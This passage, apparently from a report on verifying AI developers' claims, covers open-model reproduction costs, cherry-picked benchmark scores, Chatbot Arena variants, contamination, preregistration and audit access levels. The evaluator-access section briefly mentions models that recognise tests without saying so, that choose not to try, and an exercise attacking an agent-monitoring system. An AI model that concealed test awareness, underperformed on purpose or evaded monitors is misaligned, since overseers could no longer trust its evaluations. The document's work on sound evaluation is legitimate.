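Because the five models share a recipe, researchers can test whether the scores of smaller models predict the score of a larger one. Ai2 fitted a trend line to the scores of the four smaller models, and it predicted the largest model's score to within 0.3 points. Anyone with all five models and the evaluation code can repeat that calculation.

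Ai2 reports that further training raised the 2.7B model's score to 77.3% on MATH-500, a set of competition-style math problems. According to Park, even this release omits the further-trained models and the code used to train them. Outsiders can check what Ai2 reports about the base models, but to check the 77.3% they would have to devise the extra training themselves. If they got a lower score, they wouldn't know whether Ai2's figure was wrong or their own method was worse.

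### What outsiders found

Mo and colleagues, a team led from the University of Texas at Austin, investigated whether language models use learned facts about individual medicines or infer what they do from their names. Many drug names have an ending that indicates the drug's class, such as "-cillin" for penicillin-type antibiotics. A model could use this ending to describe a drug that barely appeared in its training data.

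Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Name?*, tested this by swapping parts of 653 real names for invented ones. For ampicillin, "dimicillin" keeps the real ending but has an invented beginning, and "dimiglimto" is invented throughout. Suppose a model picks the right definition with probability 0.9 for ampicillin, 0.8 for dimicillin and 0.3 for dimiglimto. The whole name raises the probability by 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, and the ending alone raises it by 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. The ending then accounts for 0.5/0.6, or 83%, of what the model appears to know. The team used ten invented variants of each name and calculated similar shares for the beginning alone and for the two parts together. A high share for the combination suggests that the model knows the specific drug.

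On multiple-choice questions, the 7B Olmo 3 Instruct model treated 384 of the 653 drugs (59%) much as it treated invented names. It relied mainly on the name's ending for another 120 (18%) and on the full name for 115 (18%). On questions about whether a drug treats a given condition, the shares were 51%, 12% and 26%, in the same order. The model also made mistakes one would expect from guessing by name, such as describing antazoline with the mechanism of naphazoline, a different drug.

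Different parts of the study needed different degrees of access to the models. The team could test invented drug names on ten models, including closed ones from Google and OpenAI, because the test required only the models' answers. The scoring method requires a model's probabilities, so the team applied it to Olmo and two other models with open weights. Olmo was the only model for which they could count how often each drug appeared in the training data. They also used Olmo's checkpoints to find that the model learns the meaning of drug-name endings early in training and learns about specific drugs later.

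Ai2's *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026) reports that the rarer a drug was in the training data, the more the model relied on the ending of its name, but this link is weak. In the multiple-choice test, the correlation between a drug's frequency in training and the model's reliance on the ending was −0.21 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship), so frequency accounts for only about 4% of the variation in rank. On the questions about conditions, the correlation was −0.06, too small to distinguish from zero. Both calculations leave out the drugs that the model treated like invented names. The finding that the model guesses from endings is solid, but rarity in training is only a promising start at explaining why. Readers can see this because Mo and colleagues published the figures, and anyone who doubts them can count the drug names again.

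Researchers at Johns Hopkins University asked how far one can trust a model's stated cutoff, the date at which its knowledge supposedly ends. Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025) describes the method. The team collected dated versions of documents that change over time and measured how well each model predicted each version, using perplexity, which is derived from the penalty used in training. If the average penalty per token is 2.3, the perplexity is e^2.3, or about 10, which means the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. When perplexity starts to rise for versions after a certain date, the model's knowledge of that subject probably ends around then.

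In many cases a model's knowledge ended well before its stated cutoff. The researchers traced this to the many old pages in fresh copies of the web, and to programs that remove near-duplicates but may keep the older version of a page. They ran the same test on closed models, but they could look up which versions had gone into training only where the data were public, as with Olmo. Marc Marone, one of the researchers, said that for the closed models they "can't verify our findings like we could for Olmo".

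*LLMLagBench* (2025) tested GPT-OSS-120B, whose weights OpenAI published without the training data. OpenAI had declared a cutoff of July 2024, the model's own answer was September 2021, and its reliable knowledge ended around September 2023. Outsiders can detect this mismatch using the weights alone, but they can't search the training data for its cause. A doctor who asks such a model about a treatment approved in early 2024 may get an outdated answer without any warning.

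Not every study made with Olmo needed this much openness. In its July 2026 essay, Ai2 wrote that a fully open model had been essential to all the studies it listed. One, from Northeastern University, examined how a model represents patients' gender and other traits in clinical tasks. By Ai2's account, that team needed the model's weights and activations (the numbers inside it while it works) and a single GPU, the type of chip that trains and runs language models. An ordinary open-weight model would have provided the same access. A non-profit that can't publish its data can therefore still make a good deal of outside research possible by releasing its model's weights.

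### What a full reproduction costs

The most thorough check of a fully open model is to train it again. Ettinger and colleagues published enough detail to work out the price. From the start of training to the evaluation of Olmo 3 Think 32B, about 56 days passed on a cluster of 1,024 H100 GPUs, an NVIDIA model. They assume a rent of $2 per GPU per hour, which gives

56 days × 24 hours × 1,024 GPUs × $2 = $2.75 million.

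This counts the whole cluster for the whole period, including idle GPUs. The base model took 47 of the 56 days, and Ai2 used only half the cluster for the first 9.5 of those. Adding up the hours stage by stage gives about $2.1 million for the base model. Crashes and other interruptions account for part of that cost. At the speed the team reports, the main stage should have taken about 780,000 GPU-hours, but it took about 977,000.

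Re-running the evaluations costs far less than training the model again. After one stage of the later training, Ai2 spent about 12 hours evaluating, merging and confirming its candidate models. Ettinger and colleagues don't say how many GPUs this took, but it can't have been more than the full 1,024. At $2 per GPU-hour, the cost was at most about $25,000, less than a hundredth of the cost of training the model again. A stranger who wants to check a single benchmark might rent eight GPUs for a day, which would cost $384.

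| What to repeat | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| One benchmark, on eight GPUs for a day | 192 | $384 |
| A round of evaluations for Olmo 3 Think 32B | at most 12,300 | at most $25,000 |
| The extra training that produced Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | 113,000 | $226,000 |
| The main training stage of Olmo 3 7B, at the reported speed | 214,000 | $430,000 |
| All training up to Olmo 3 Think 32B | 1,376,000 | $2.75 million |

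The table leaves out salaries and the experiments that led to the recipe. Someone who repeats the work can skip most of those experiments, and that saved effort is a large part of what the developer gives away.

At these prices, few people check the largest claims by repeating the work. Ai2 reported in October 2026 that Google had recreated the Olmo 3 7B training run with its own software and chips. This is strong evidence that the published recipe is complete, because someone with different tools could follow it. But Google is one of the world's richest companies, and it had its own reason to repeat the run, since it rents out those chips.

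A university group could afford to repeat Olmicro's training. Ai2 says the main training stage of the smallest model takes about a day on one machine with eight NVIDIA B300 GPUs, or 192 GPU-hours. If a B300 rents for $5 an hour, that costs $960. The largest model takes about a week on 16 such machines, or roughly $108,000 at the same rate. But repeating a result at 275 million parameters doesn't confirm a claim about a model a hundred times larger.

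### What publication leaves unproved

A public corpus can go uninspected because of its size. Olmo 3's main training mix holds about 5.9 trillion tokens, or roughly 4.4 trillion words. A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need more than 33,000 years to read it. Liu (2025), in *Navigating the Ocean of Language Model Training Data*, identifies this size as the obstacle to analysis and describes infini-gram, a search engine that quickly counts exact phrases in such collections. Mo and colleagues used it for their drug names. But an exact search finds only the wording someone thought to enter, so it would miss a reworded test question. A study made with Olmo 3 found that reworded copies can inflate scores.

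Inspection also takes time. The drug study appeared about seven months after Olmo 3, and until then anyone who asked the model about antazoline had no more protection than the user of a closed model. A developer that relies on outside scrutiny should therefore say who has examined the release and which parts they examined, so that readers can tell which parts remain unexamined.

Large training runs also don't repeat exactly. Computers round sums, so the order of addition can slightly change the result. On an ordinary computer, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001 if the first two numbers are added first, and to 0.6 if the last two are. In a large run, many GPUs combine their results, and the order can vary with the hardware and software. Each tiny difference changes the weights from which the next step starts. *Stanford's Marin foundation model*, from Google, calls complete reproducibility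 "a formidable engineering problem" that requires control over every source of variation.

Even if everyone is honest, two runs will therefore usually produce files with different hashes, so people have to compare the models by their behaviour. If a second run scores two points lower on a benchmark, the gap could be chance or a sign that the developer left something out, and nobody can tell which without knowing how much such runs normally differ. A developer could measure this by training the same model several times, but hardly anyone can afford that at $2.75 million a run. A laboratory could repeat the main stage for the smallest Olmicro ten times for about $10,000, though larger models may vary by a different amount.

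Copyright claims can lead to data being removed from a release after publication. The Pile, the dataset used to train Pythia, included a collection of nearly 200,000 books, many under copyright. In 2023 a Danish rights group got the host to remove the collection. Anyone repeating Pythia's training now has to find another copy of the books, which carries legal risk, or train without them and get a somewhat different model. When IFM launched K2 Horizon, it said that it discloses how it built and mixed any data it can't redistribute. Readers can judge that description, but they can't search the missing data for a test question.

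Privacy causes a similar problem. Someone who finds their home address in a published corpus may ask the developer to delete it, and every deletion makes the public copy a little less like the text the model was trained on. The developer can number each version, publish its hash and state how many documents it has removed, so that outsiders know how much the copy they are searching differs from the original.

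A published dataset also doesn't prove that the developer trained the model on nothing else, such as a hidden file of test questions. Repeating the whole training run on the published data might expose such a file if the second model scored much lower, though a small gap could also be due to chance.

Frequent checkpoints allow a cheaper test. If the developer has also published the optimiser states and the order of the data, an outsider can start from one checkpoint, train on the published text up to the next, and check whether the result is close to the published one. Park gives estimated training times for the five Olmicro models that add up to about 27,600 GPU-hours. Across 1,707 checkpoints, that averages about 16 GPU-hours per stretch, or $80 at $5 per GPU-hour. The comparison would probably reveal a large amount of hidden data in that stretch, but it might miss a few hundred test questions,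 because their effect could be smaller than the ordinary difference between two runs on the same data.

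## Fixing the tests before the results are known

A developer can publish every file behind its model and still mislead readers with true scores, by running several tests and reporting only the best result. The auditors of the imaginary guardrail learned that the developer had tried twelve sets of requests and reported one. This practice, called selective reporting, doesn't require bad intentions. An engineer who suspects a bug and reruns the test after a disappointing score, but never after a good one, will push the published figure upwards.

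### How true scores mislead

A developer can choose the benchmark, the settings, the model version and when to stop testing. The settings include the wording of the instructions, the number of worked examples given to the model first, and whether refusals count as wrong answers or are left out.

The choice of settings alone can reverse an experiment's conclusion. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) tested language models for anchoring, the human tendency to shift estimates towards a number just seen. The simulation covered 2,430 defensible combinations of model, instructions, question content and other choices. Some combinations showed strong anchoring, some none, and some the reverse. A researcher could pick three models that agreed and report a consistent effect across model families. In experiments on people, the cost of recruiting participants limits this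 kind of search, but another run on a language model takes seconds and costs pennies.

When a developer stops testing also matters. Suppose it compares a new model with an old one that is equally good, checks the results up to five times at equal intervals, and stops as soon as the difference is significant at the usual 5% level. It will falsely report a difference about 14% of the time, or about 19% of the time with ten checks.

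The effect of choosing between versions is easy to calculate. Take ten variants of a model that are equally able, each with a true score of 60%, and give each its own random draw of 500 questions. Some variants will get easier draws than others. The standard error, the typical size of this luck, is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 500) = 0.022, or 2.2 points.

The highest of ten independent results is on average 1.54 standard errors, or 3.4 points, above the true value. The developer will therefore typically report about 63.4% for a model whose true score is 60%. If the developer retested that model on 500 new questions, the expected score would be 60%.

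| Equal variants tested | Average excess in the best score | Chance that the best score's 95% interval lies wholly above the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 2.5% |
| 2 | 1.2 points | 5% |
| 10 | 3.4 points | 22% |
| 27 | 4.4 points | 50% |
| 50 | 4.9 points | 72% |

A longer test reduces the problem slowly. With 2,000 questions each, the best of ten variants would still score 1.7 points too high. If all ten answered the same 500 questions, an easy set would raise all their scores, and the developer would gain less by choosing among them. Real variants also differ in ability, so the winner probably is somewhat better than the rest, though by less than its score suggests. Ten attempts cost less than $4,000, based on the earlier estimate of $384 for a day's testing on eight GPUs.

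### Twenty-seven private variants

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that began in 2023, ranks models by votes. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that estimates each model's strength from its wins and losses, adjusting for the strength of its opponents. On the Arena's scale, a model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their contests, and an 11-point lead corresponds to about 52%.

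*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) combined records of 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. The researchers also collected contests from the site between January and March 2025 to find models that companies were testing in secret. They counted 27 private variants from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Another 16 from Meta were on the Arena's separate leaderboard for images. They found no private variants from academic laboratories. The companies could publish the variant they liked and withhold the other scores.

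Singh and colleagues then tried the method themselves. They submitted two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the Arena that they matched. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

LMArena, the Arena's operator, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the difference between their scores could be noise. That is correct, but a developer who can submit twice and keep the higher score benefits from this noise. If the margins of about 21 points are the usual 95% intervals, the better of two identical copies would on average score 6 points too high, and the best of 27 about 21 points too high.

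LMArena also argued that this advantage fades, because a released model keeps collecting votes and the lucky early ones count for less. It put the remaining gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. A rough calculation gives a similar figure, since the standard error with 3,000 votes is about 6 points and the best of 50 equal variants would start about 14 points too high. The simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* suggested a much larger gain, but its size depends on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers had to assume. The paper also reports this gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another.

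LMArena therefore has the stronger argument about luck. Fresh votes don't remove the advantage of choosing among variants that really differ, but LMArena considers that advantage healthy because it helps developers find their best model. However, the chosen model may be best only at pleasing Arena voters. Singh and colleagues found that further training on Arena data raised a model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that this result is weak evidence about human votes because ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions marked by a language model.

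The two sides also disagree about fairness. LMArena says that any developer may test as many variants as its system can handle, and that it published this policy in March 2024. Singh and colleagues suspect that only some developers knew. Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product.

In its reply, LMArena did not agree to publish the losing scores. It says it has always published results only for publicly available models. It promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, it would label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in. Singh and colleagues wanted the Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit how many variants a developer could test at once, for example to three. A reader who knew that a model was the best of 27 variants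 could at least discount its score.

### Questions the model has nearly seen

A score can also be too high because the model's training data contained the test questions. Developers search the data for exact copies, but they rarely catch questions rewritten with new names and a new story. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for such rewritten questions in the training data of Olmo 3. Most of the team works at the research consultancy Arb Research.

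The team sampled 1% of the data from the main training stages and used all the data from the later stages. A program converted each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings got similar lists, and picked out the closest matches to each test question. A language model then judged whether learning to solve the training item would be enough to solve the test question. The team checked 190 of these judgments by hand and found that the model wrongly flagged at most 5.5% of unrelated pairs. With 100 candidates per question, that error rate could make nearly every question look contaminated, so a stronger model rechecked the flagged pairs.

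The data contained at least one rewritten version of every question in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and of 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a site for programming contests. The team also tried the filters that developers use to remove test questions, and no single filter caught more than 6.5% of the rewritten versions. The data for one late training stage also contained plain copies of at least 49.5% of the questions in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which Ai2 reports scores. Ai2 has since corrected the error.

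To find out whether such twins matter, Spiesberger and colleagues first estimated how common they are. About 40% of the closest 0.1% of matches to an MBPP question were true twins, or about 4 in every 10,000 training examples. The researchers then turned to MuSR, a benchmark of long reasoning puzzles such as murder mysteries, because they had found no twins of its questions in Olmo's data. They trained one copy of the Olmo base model on 10,000 ordinary examples, and a second copy on the same set with 500 examples replaced by four rewritten versions of each of 125 MuSR questions.

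After ten passes through the data, the second copy scored 11.4 points higher than the first on 125 other MuSR questions, none of which had a counterpart in its training data. Two Chinese Qwen models gained 9.9 and 11.4 points. With more of this training, Olmo's score on questions it had not seen rose from 66% to as much as 88%, while its score on a different set of detective puzzles stayed flat. The models seem to have learned how to do this particular test.

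The effect was uneven. In the Olmo experiment it appeared only late in training, and part of the gap arose because the clean copy got worse. The detective puzzles are a weak comparison, since Olmo barely beats guessing on them. Training on paraphrased ZebraLogic puzzles hardly raised the score, and training on more heavily rewritten ones lowered it. Rewritten MBPP exercises raised scores on a separate programming test from 55% to 67%, which looks more like better programming skill than familiarity with the test. The real data contained no twins of MuSR questions, so the experiment doesn't show that Olmo's published MuSR score is wrong.

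The search was possible only because the corpus is open, and Ai2 lists the study among the benefits of openness. Spiesberger and colleagues warn against concluding that Olmo is more contaminated than other models. If buyers punished Ai2 for a problem that its rivals may share but nobody can look for, they would encourage developers to keep their data secret.

### Preregistration

Preregistration, the oldest remedy for selective reporting, means that researchers publish what they will measure and how they will analyse it before running an experiment. It has long been mandatory for clinical trials. In AI it is still optional, and *Reproducibility* (2025) noted that the field's journals and conferences did not require it. Researchers in other fields who have tried preregistration generally recommend it, though they report more stress and longer projects.

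Stanford's open Marin project is the most instructive case among model developers. Its researchers describe an experiment in a public entry on the software site GitHub and later add the data and a conclusion. They also register forecasts, including one for a family of models called Delphi. They fitted a curve to the losses (the average penalty described earlier) of small models and extended it to predict the loss of the largest one. According to Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the page for one of the smaller models, the forecast was within 0.2% of the result and needed a three-hundredth of the computing power of the large run.

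Marin's forecasts for two larger models missed. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, said the team had registered a loss of 2.252 for a model with 129 billion parameters. The model finished with a lower loss, so the forecast was too pessimistic. For a run with about 535 billion parameters, *Meta Models* (2026) compared Marin's official forecast with 14 later checkpoints and found an average error of 0.0576, which puts the perplexity off by about 6%. The paper's own method had an error of 0.0216, though it had the advantage of data from the first 3.84% of the run. The official forecast included no margin of error, so nobody could say whether a miss of that size should cause concern. Outsiders could measure the miss because Marin had fixed the forecast beforehand and kept its logs public.

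Marin's record also shows how plans change. Marin says it chose a training schedule for its 8B model that did not require it to register in advance when it would lower the learning rate. The team changed the batch size, another part of the schedule, during the run. Such changes are normal in engineering and harmless if readers can find them. Marin's hand-edited list of experiments, *Selected Experiment Reports*, includes only those with at least one run or report, so a reader looking for abandoned work should go to the original entries.

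Registering a forecast of the loss protects only claims about the loss. A hospital would care more about a registered test for dangerous answers. Preregistration works in medicine because the patients' results don't exist yet. But if the model already exists, a researcher can run that test privately, find the settings that give the desired answer, and then register those settings.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes registering a test now and running it on the next suitable model that any named company releases. The researchers tried this on two tasks with known answers. In one, models had to say which peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI. The researchers presumed that none were, since the reviews predate widely available chatbots. In the other, models compared people's food diaries from two consecutive days,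 where the second day was lower in calories about half the time. Settings that produced a false finding on one model did not produce one on the next model in 73.9% of cases for the reviews and 72.7% for the diaries. The team then registered its own experiment in March 2026. Of seven settings that had produced false findings on the previous model, six did not do so on the next one released.

Some of that success was probably regression to the mean. The diary test counted a score of 53 out of 100 as a false finding, and a model guessing at random would score 53 or higher about 31% of the time. Still, registering tests in advance suits a developer well, because the developer can do it before it finishes training the model they will evaluate.

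Preregistration stops a developer from changing what it set out to test after seeing the results. A developer can evade it by testing an earlier checkpoint first, by registering ten plans and citing one, or by writing a plan so vague that any result fits. Vaccaro's template therefore calls for the exact model version, the full instructions, the rule for refusals, and a history of earlier trials. That history still depends on the developer reporting it truthfully. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting tests, covers whether the people who built the test registered its design before building it.

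### Shared software and protocols

Two honest teams can get different scores from the same model on the same benchmark. In 2023 Hugging Face, a company that hosts models, compared three programs for running the MMLU benchmark. Meta's LLaMA 65B scored about 64% with two of them and about 49% with the third. The first two checked only which answer letter the model preferred, while the third compared the probabilities of each full answer, letter and text.

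The third program was a version of EleutherAI's evaluation harness, free software that runs many benchmarks on many models with the same code. A shared program stops developers from scoring their own model under one rule and a rival's under another. But as the MMLU case showed, a shared rule can be a poor one. The harness also has different versions and options, so a developer should name the ones it will use before testing. Otherwise it can try them all and publish the best result.

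Ai2's 2024 OLMES standard leaves fewer choices open by fixing the format of the questions, the worked examples and the scoring for a set of multiple-choice benchmarks. Because small models often can't answer by letter, OLMES tests each model both with letters and by the probability of each answer's text, and keeps the better score. Keeping the better score can raise a model's result, but readers know about the rule and it applies to every model. Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, saves a log of each run with the settings, the questions and the model's answers. A reader with the log can see whether a high score came from a faulty marking rule, but the developer can still run Inspect ten times and publish only one log.

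Using the same instructions for every model isn't always fair either. In 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments' testing bodies, completed guidance on this, its first according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The network's *Best Practice* separates how answers are scored, which should always be the same, from how testers obtain them. If testers want to know the most a model can do, they may have to adapt the instructions to it, because instructions that suit one model may confuse another. They should then record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

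A developer can exploit that exception by spending a month adjusting the instructions for its own model and an afternoon on its rival's, then reporting that both got "the best instructions we found". A stated limit, such as 20 attempts for each model, would make the comparison fairer and easier to check.

### Held-out questions, error bars and a count of the runs

Keeping questions or answers private, as FrontierMath does with part of its mathematics benchmark, stops most direct contamination because a developer can't train on material it has never had. But a developer can still submit many variants of a model and keep the best, as happened on Chatbot Arena, where visitors' future requests are a kind of held-out set. A model may also improve on hidden questions by training on published examples that closely resemble them, as Olmo did with MuSR. Adding new types of question guards against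 this better than adding more questions of the old type.

Error bars keep readers from making too much of a small lead, such as 72% against 70% in the earlier example. If both models answered the same questions, a paired comparison is more precise. Suppose two models each score about 60% on the same 500 questions. The first gets 40 questions right that the second gets wrong, the second gets 25 right that the first gets wrong, and they agree on the other 435. The first model leads by 15 questions, or 3 points, with a standard error of 1.6 points. The standard error would be about 3.1 points if each model had answered a separate random sample of 500 questions. Pairing reduces it because questions on which the models agree add no noise to the difference.

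An ordinary error bar accounts for chance in a single test, but not for picking the best of several results. When a developer tests ten equally good variants and reports the best score, the error bar is the same width as if it had tested only one model, and the table above shows that the whole bar lies above the true score 22% of the time. The developer can correct this by testing the winner once more on new questions and reporting only the second score.

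A developer can address selection directly by promising to report every run. If it keeps the promise, readers can see all ten scores and average them or discount the best. But the developer decides what counts as a run. It may describe nine of the ten as debugging, or practise on a close copy of the benchmark and run the real one once. When it tests a model on its own computers, outsiders cannot count the runs. The operator of a leaderboard or an evaluator's server has a record of every submission and can publish the number without relying on the developer.

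### When silence counts as bad news

Economists have an argument that all these rules might be unnecessary. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that a seller who can prove the quality of its goods will do so, because buyers will take silence as a bad sign. Economists call this result "unraveling".

Suppose developers have safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each knows its own score and can prove it at no cost. If nobody published, buyers would assume the average, 50, so every developer above 50 would do better by publishing. The remaining developers would then average 25, so those between 25 and 50 would publish too. The next average would be 12.5, and the process would continue until only a developer with a score of zero had no reason to publish. Disclosure therefore doesn't have to be mandatory, and buyers are right to assume that a developer that doesn't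 publish has a score of zero.

The argument needs buyers to be certain that the developer has a score. Ronald Dye, an accounting researcher, showed in 1985 what happens when they aren't. Suppose half the developers have run the test, the other half haven't, and outsiders can't tell which is which. A silent developer may have a bad score or none at all. Let t be the score that buyers assume when they hear nothing. Developers with a score below t stay silent, and t must equal the true average of all the silent developers, tested and untested. With scores measured from 0 to 1, this gives

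t² + 2t − 1 = 0, so t = 0.41.

Any developer that scored below 41 can stay silent and pass for one that never ran the test, and buyers treat both groups as if they had scored 41. Even if 90% of developers had run the test, those that scored below 24 could still hide their results this way. The unraveling stops early because buyers can believe a developer that says "we haven't tested that."

For most AI tests, a developer's claim that it never ran the test is believable. The hospital in the earlier example can't tell whether the non-profit never tried its medicines chatbot in French or tried it and disliked the result. The other premises are shaky too. Proving a result may expose private data, and a developer may keep some results back because they would help an attacker. Developers also report many scores on many tests, so a buyer may not notice which one is missing. People may also be too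 trusting. In laboratory experiments by the economists Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, participants weren't suspicious enough of those who withheld information.

Preregistration lets buyers know when a developer should have a test result. If the non-profit registers a French test with a date for the result, and the date passes without one being published, a hospital knows that the non-profit either has a result or broke its plan. The hospital can reasonably ask why and assume the worst until it gets an answer. Laws or contracts that require a particular test have the same effect, as does a leaderboard that publishes how many variants each developer submitted. Preregistration works only if developers register their tests and buyers check the register.

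### Whether the test measures the right thing

A developer could follow every rule so far and still measure something that hardly matters. Suppose the non-profit registers a multiple-choice exam on drug classes, runs it once with shared software and reports a score of 90% with an error bar. Mo and colleagues found that Olmo often inferred what a drug does from the ending of its name. A model could pass the exam this way and then give wrong advice about a drug with a misleading name. Patients also misspell drug names, forget to mention the other medicines they take, and don't offer a chatbot four possible answers.

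The International Network asks testers to write down what they want to measure before they choose a benchmark, to say what the benchmark leaves out, and to test under conditions close to real use. It also warns that automatic marking can draw testers towards whatever a machine can score. A program can easily mark a multiple-choice answer, but deciding whether a worried parent would misread a sentence about doses takes judgment. Shared protocols can make this worse, because once every developer reports the same convenient score, a developer that uses a slower and more realistic test can't easily compare itself with the others.

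Early registration also has a drawback here, since a developer may discover halfway through that its test is bad. It should then run the registered test anyway, publish the result, and report the better test beside it as a later addition. If it quietly replaces the first test, readers can't tell whether it wanted a better test or wanted to avoid a bad result.

When a program does the marking, the International Network wants testers to compare its marks with human ones on a representative sample. The non-profit should choose carefully which comparison it reports. Suppose a pharmacist reads 1,000 of the chatbot's answers and finds 20 dangerous ones. The marking program catches 16 of them and wrongly flags 10 safe answers. It agrees with the pharmacist on 98.6% of the answers but misses one in five of the dangerous ones.

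## Giving outside evaluators enough access

A developer can follow every rule for honest testing and still miss a fault, because the people who choose the tests often share the assumptions of the people who built the model. Outside evaluators bring different assumptions, but their access limits what they can find. Brundage and colleagues reported that most evaluators of frontier systems had no more access than ordinary users at the end of 2025.

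### What each form of access can expose

Anyone can open the medicines chatbot's website and ask about doses. This exposes bad answers, but only once patients can get them too. It also doesn't show why the chatbot responded as it did. If it won't explain how to make a poison, the model may lack the information, it may have the information and refuse to give it, or a separate filter may have blocked the answer. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) add in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that limits on the number of requests can leave evaluators with too small a sample to draw a firm conclusion.

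Outside testing before release lets the developer fix faults before they harm anyone. The developer can also give early testers a version without refusals or filters, so they can measure what the model could do if its safeguards failed. But early testers are often short of time. According to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. That is long enough to run an existing test, but it leaves little time to design a new one or to discover that a low score came from a bug in the test software. On a test of dangerous abilities, such a bug makes the model look safer than it is.

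Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but companies often show users only a summary. Evaluators who can read the full text may see whether a model failed at a task or chose not to try, and whether it wrote that it was probably being tested. If a model recognises nine tests in ten, as in the earlier example, these comments help evaluators estimate roughly how many results to discount. The estimate may be too low, since a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

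Evaluators who can read a model's probabilities need far fewer queries to find rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a dangerous one-word answer once in 1,000 tries. An evaluator who asks the question 300 times has a 74% chance of never seeing that answer (0.999³⁰⁰ = 0.74), but one who can read the probabilities sees the 0.001 after asking once. This works less well for long answers, because the same bad advice can be worded in thousands of ways. Evaluators who have the weights can also train the model further, which may bring out abilities that prompting had not.

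None of this shows an evaluator how the developer behaves. Internal documents can reveal abandoned tests, past incidents and objections to a release. But the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI developers, points out that documents describe how a system was designed to run, which may differ from how it does run. Hands-on testing can reveal the difference. METR reports that in early 2026 one of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

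Interviews can show whether staff follow the documents. An engineer might mention that the team usually fills in the release checklist after the release. Evaluators learn less if the employer chooses whom they meet or sits in on the conversation.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Developers could use the word "audited" for anything from three weeks of questions to several years of inspection. Brundage and colleagues therefore proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in January 2026. Each level adds to the access evaluators get at the level below.

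| Level and duration | Access | Methods | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited: weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with reasoning, probabilities and removable filters; a few internal documents; written statements from the company | Private tests, some attacks on the safeguards, interviews with key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
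| AAL-2, moderate: months at least | Some model internals; samples of logs and training data; records of computing use, decisions and incidents | Repeating some internal tests, longer attacks, interviews across departments, checking that the audited model is the one in use | Negligence, cherry-picked results, broken rules in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
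| AAL-3, high: several years | Everything about every model; authority to examine any process or decision | Continuous monitoring, review of major decisions as they happen | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Tampered monitoring or hardware; collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4, very high: continuous | Tamper-evident records of all computing; full access for several independent teams | Unannounced inspections, hardware checks, rewards for whistleblowers | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

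They estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, though they thought heavy investment might make them possible in 2027.

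The two lower levels may catch error but are unlikely to catch deceit. Take the developer that tried twelve sets of requests on its guardrail and reported only the best. At AAL-1, the auditors would largely take its word for how many sets it had tried. At AAL-2, they would read a sample of its test logs. If eleven of 200 logs record the unreported sets, auditors who draw 20 at random have about a 70% chance of drawing at least one of the eleven. They would probably catch a developer that had been careless, or had cherry-picked its results without hiding the evidence.

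A developer that wanted to deceive the auditors would delete the eleven logs first, and no sample of the remaining 189 would show anything wrong. To notice the gap, the auditors would need records that the developer can't secretly edit, such as a complete account of what its computers were doing that month. The scale requires such records only at AAL-3 and above. Donors should therefore understand that an AAL-1 or AAL-2 audit is carried out on the assumption that the developer is honest.

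### What a fully open non-profit already provides

Brundage and colleagues wrote for developers that keep their weights secret, and say that only some of their proposals apply to open-weight models. They also define frontier systems as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best, which would exclude the medicines chatbot. Their list of requirements is still useful for finding what a fully open developer has left unexamined.

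| What auditors need | What a fully open release provides | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| The model and its internals | Everything, for released models | Models the developer trained and never released |
| Versions without safeguards | Base models and checkpoints from before safety training | Filters and standing instructions that exist only on the website |
| Training data and logs | Everything for released models, though not proof that the developer used nothing else | Data and logs from abandoned runs |
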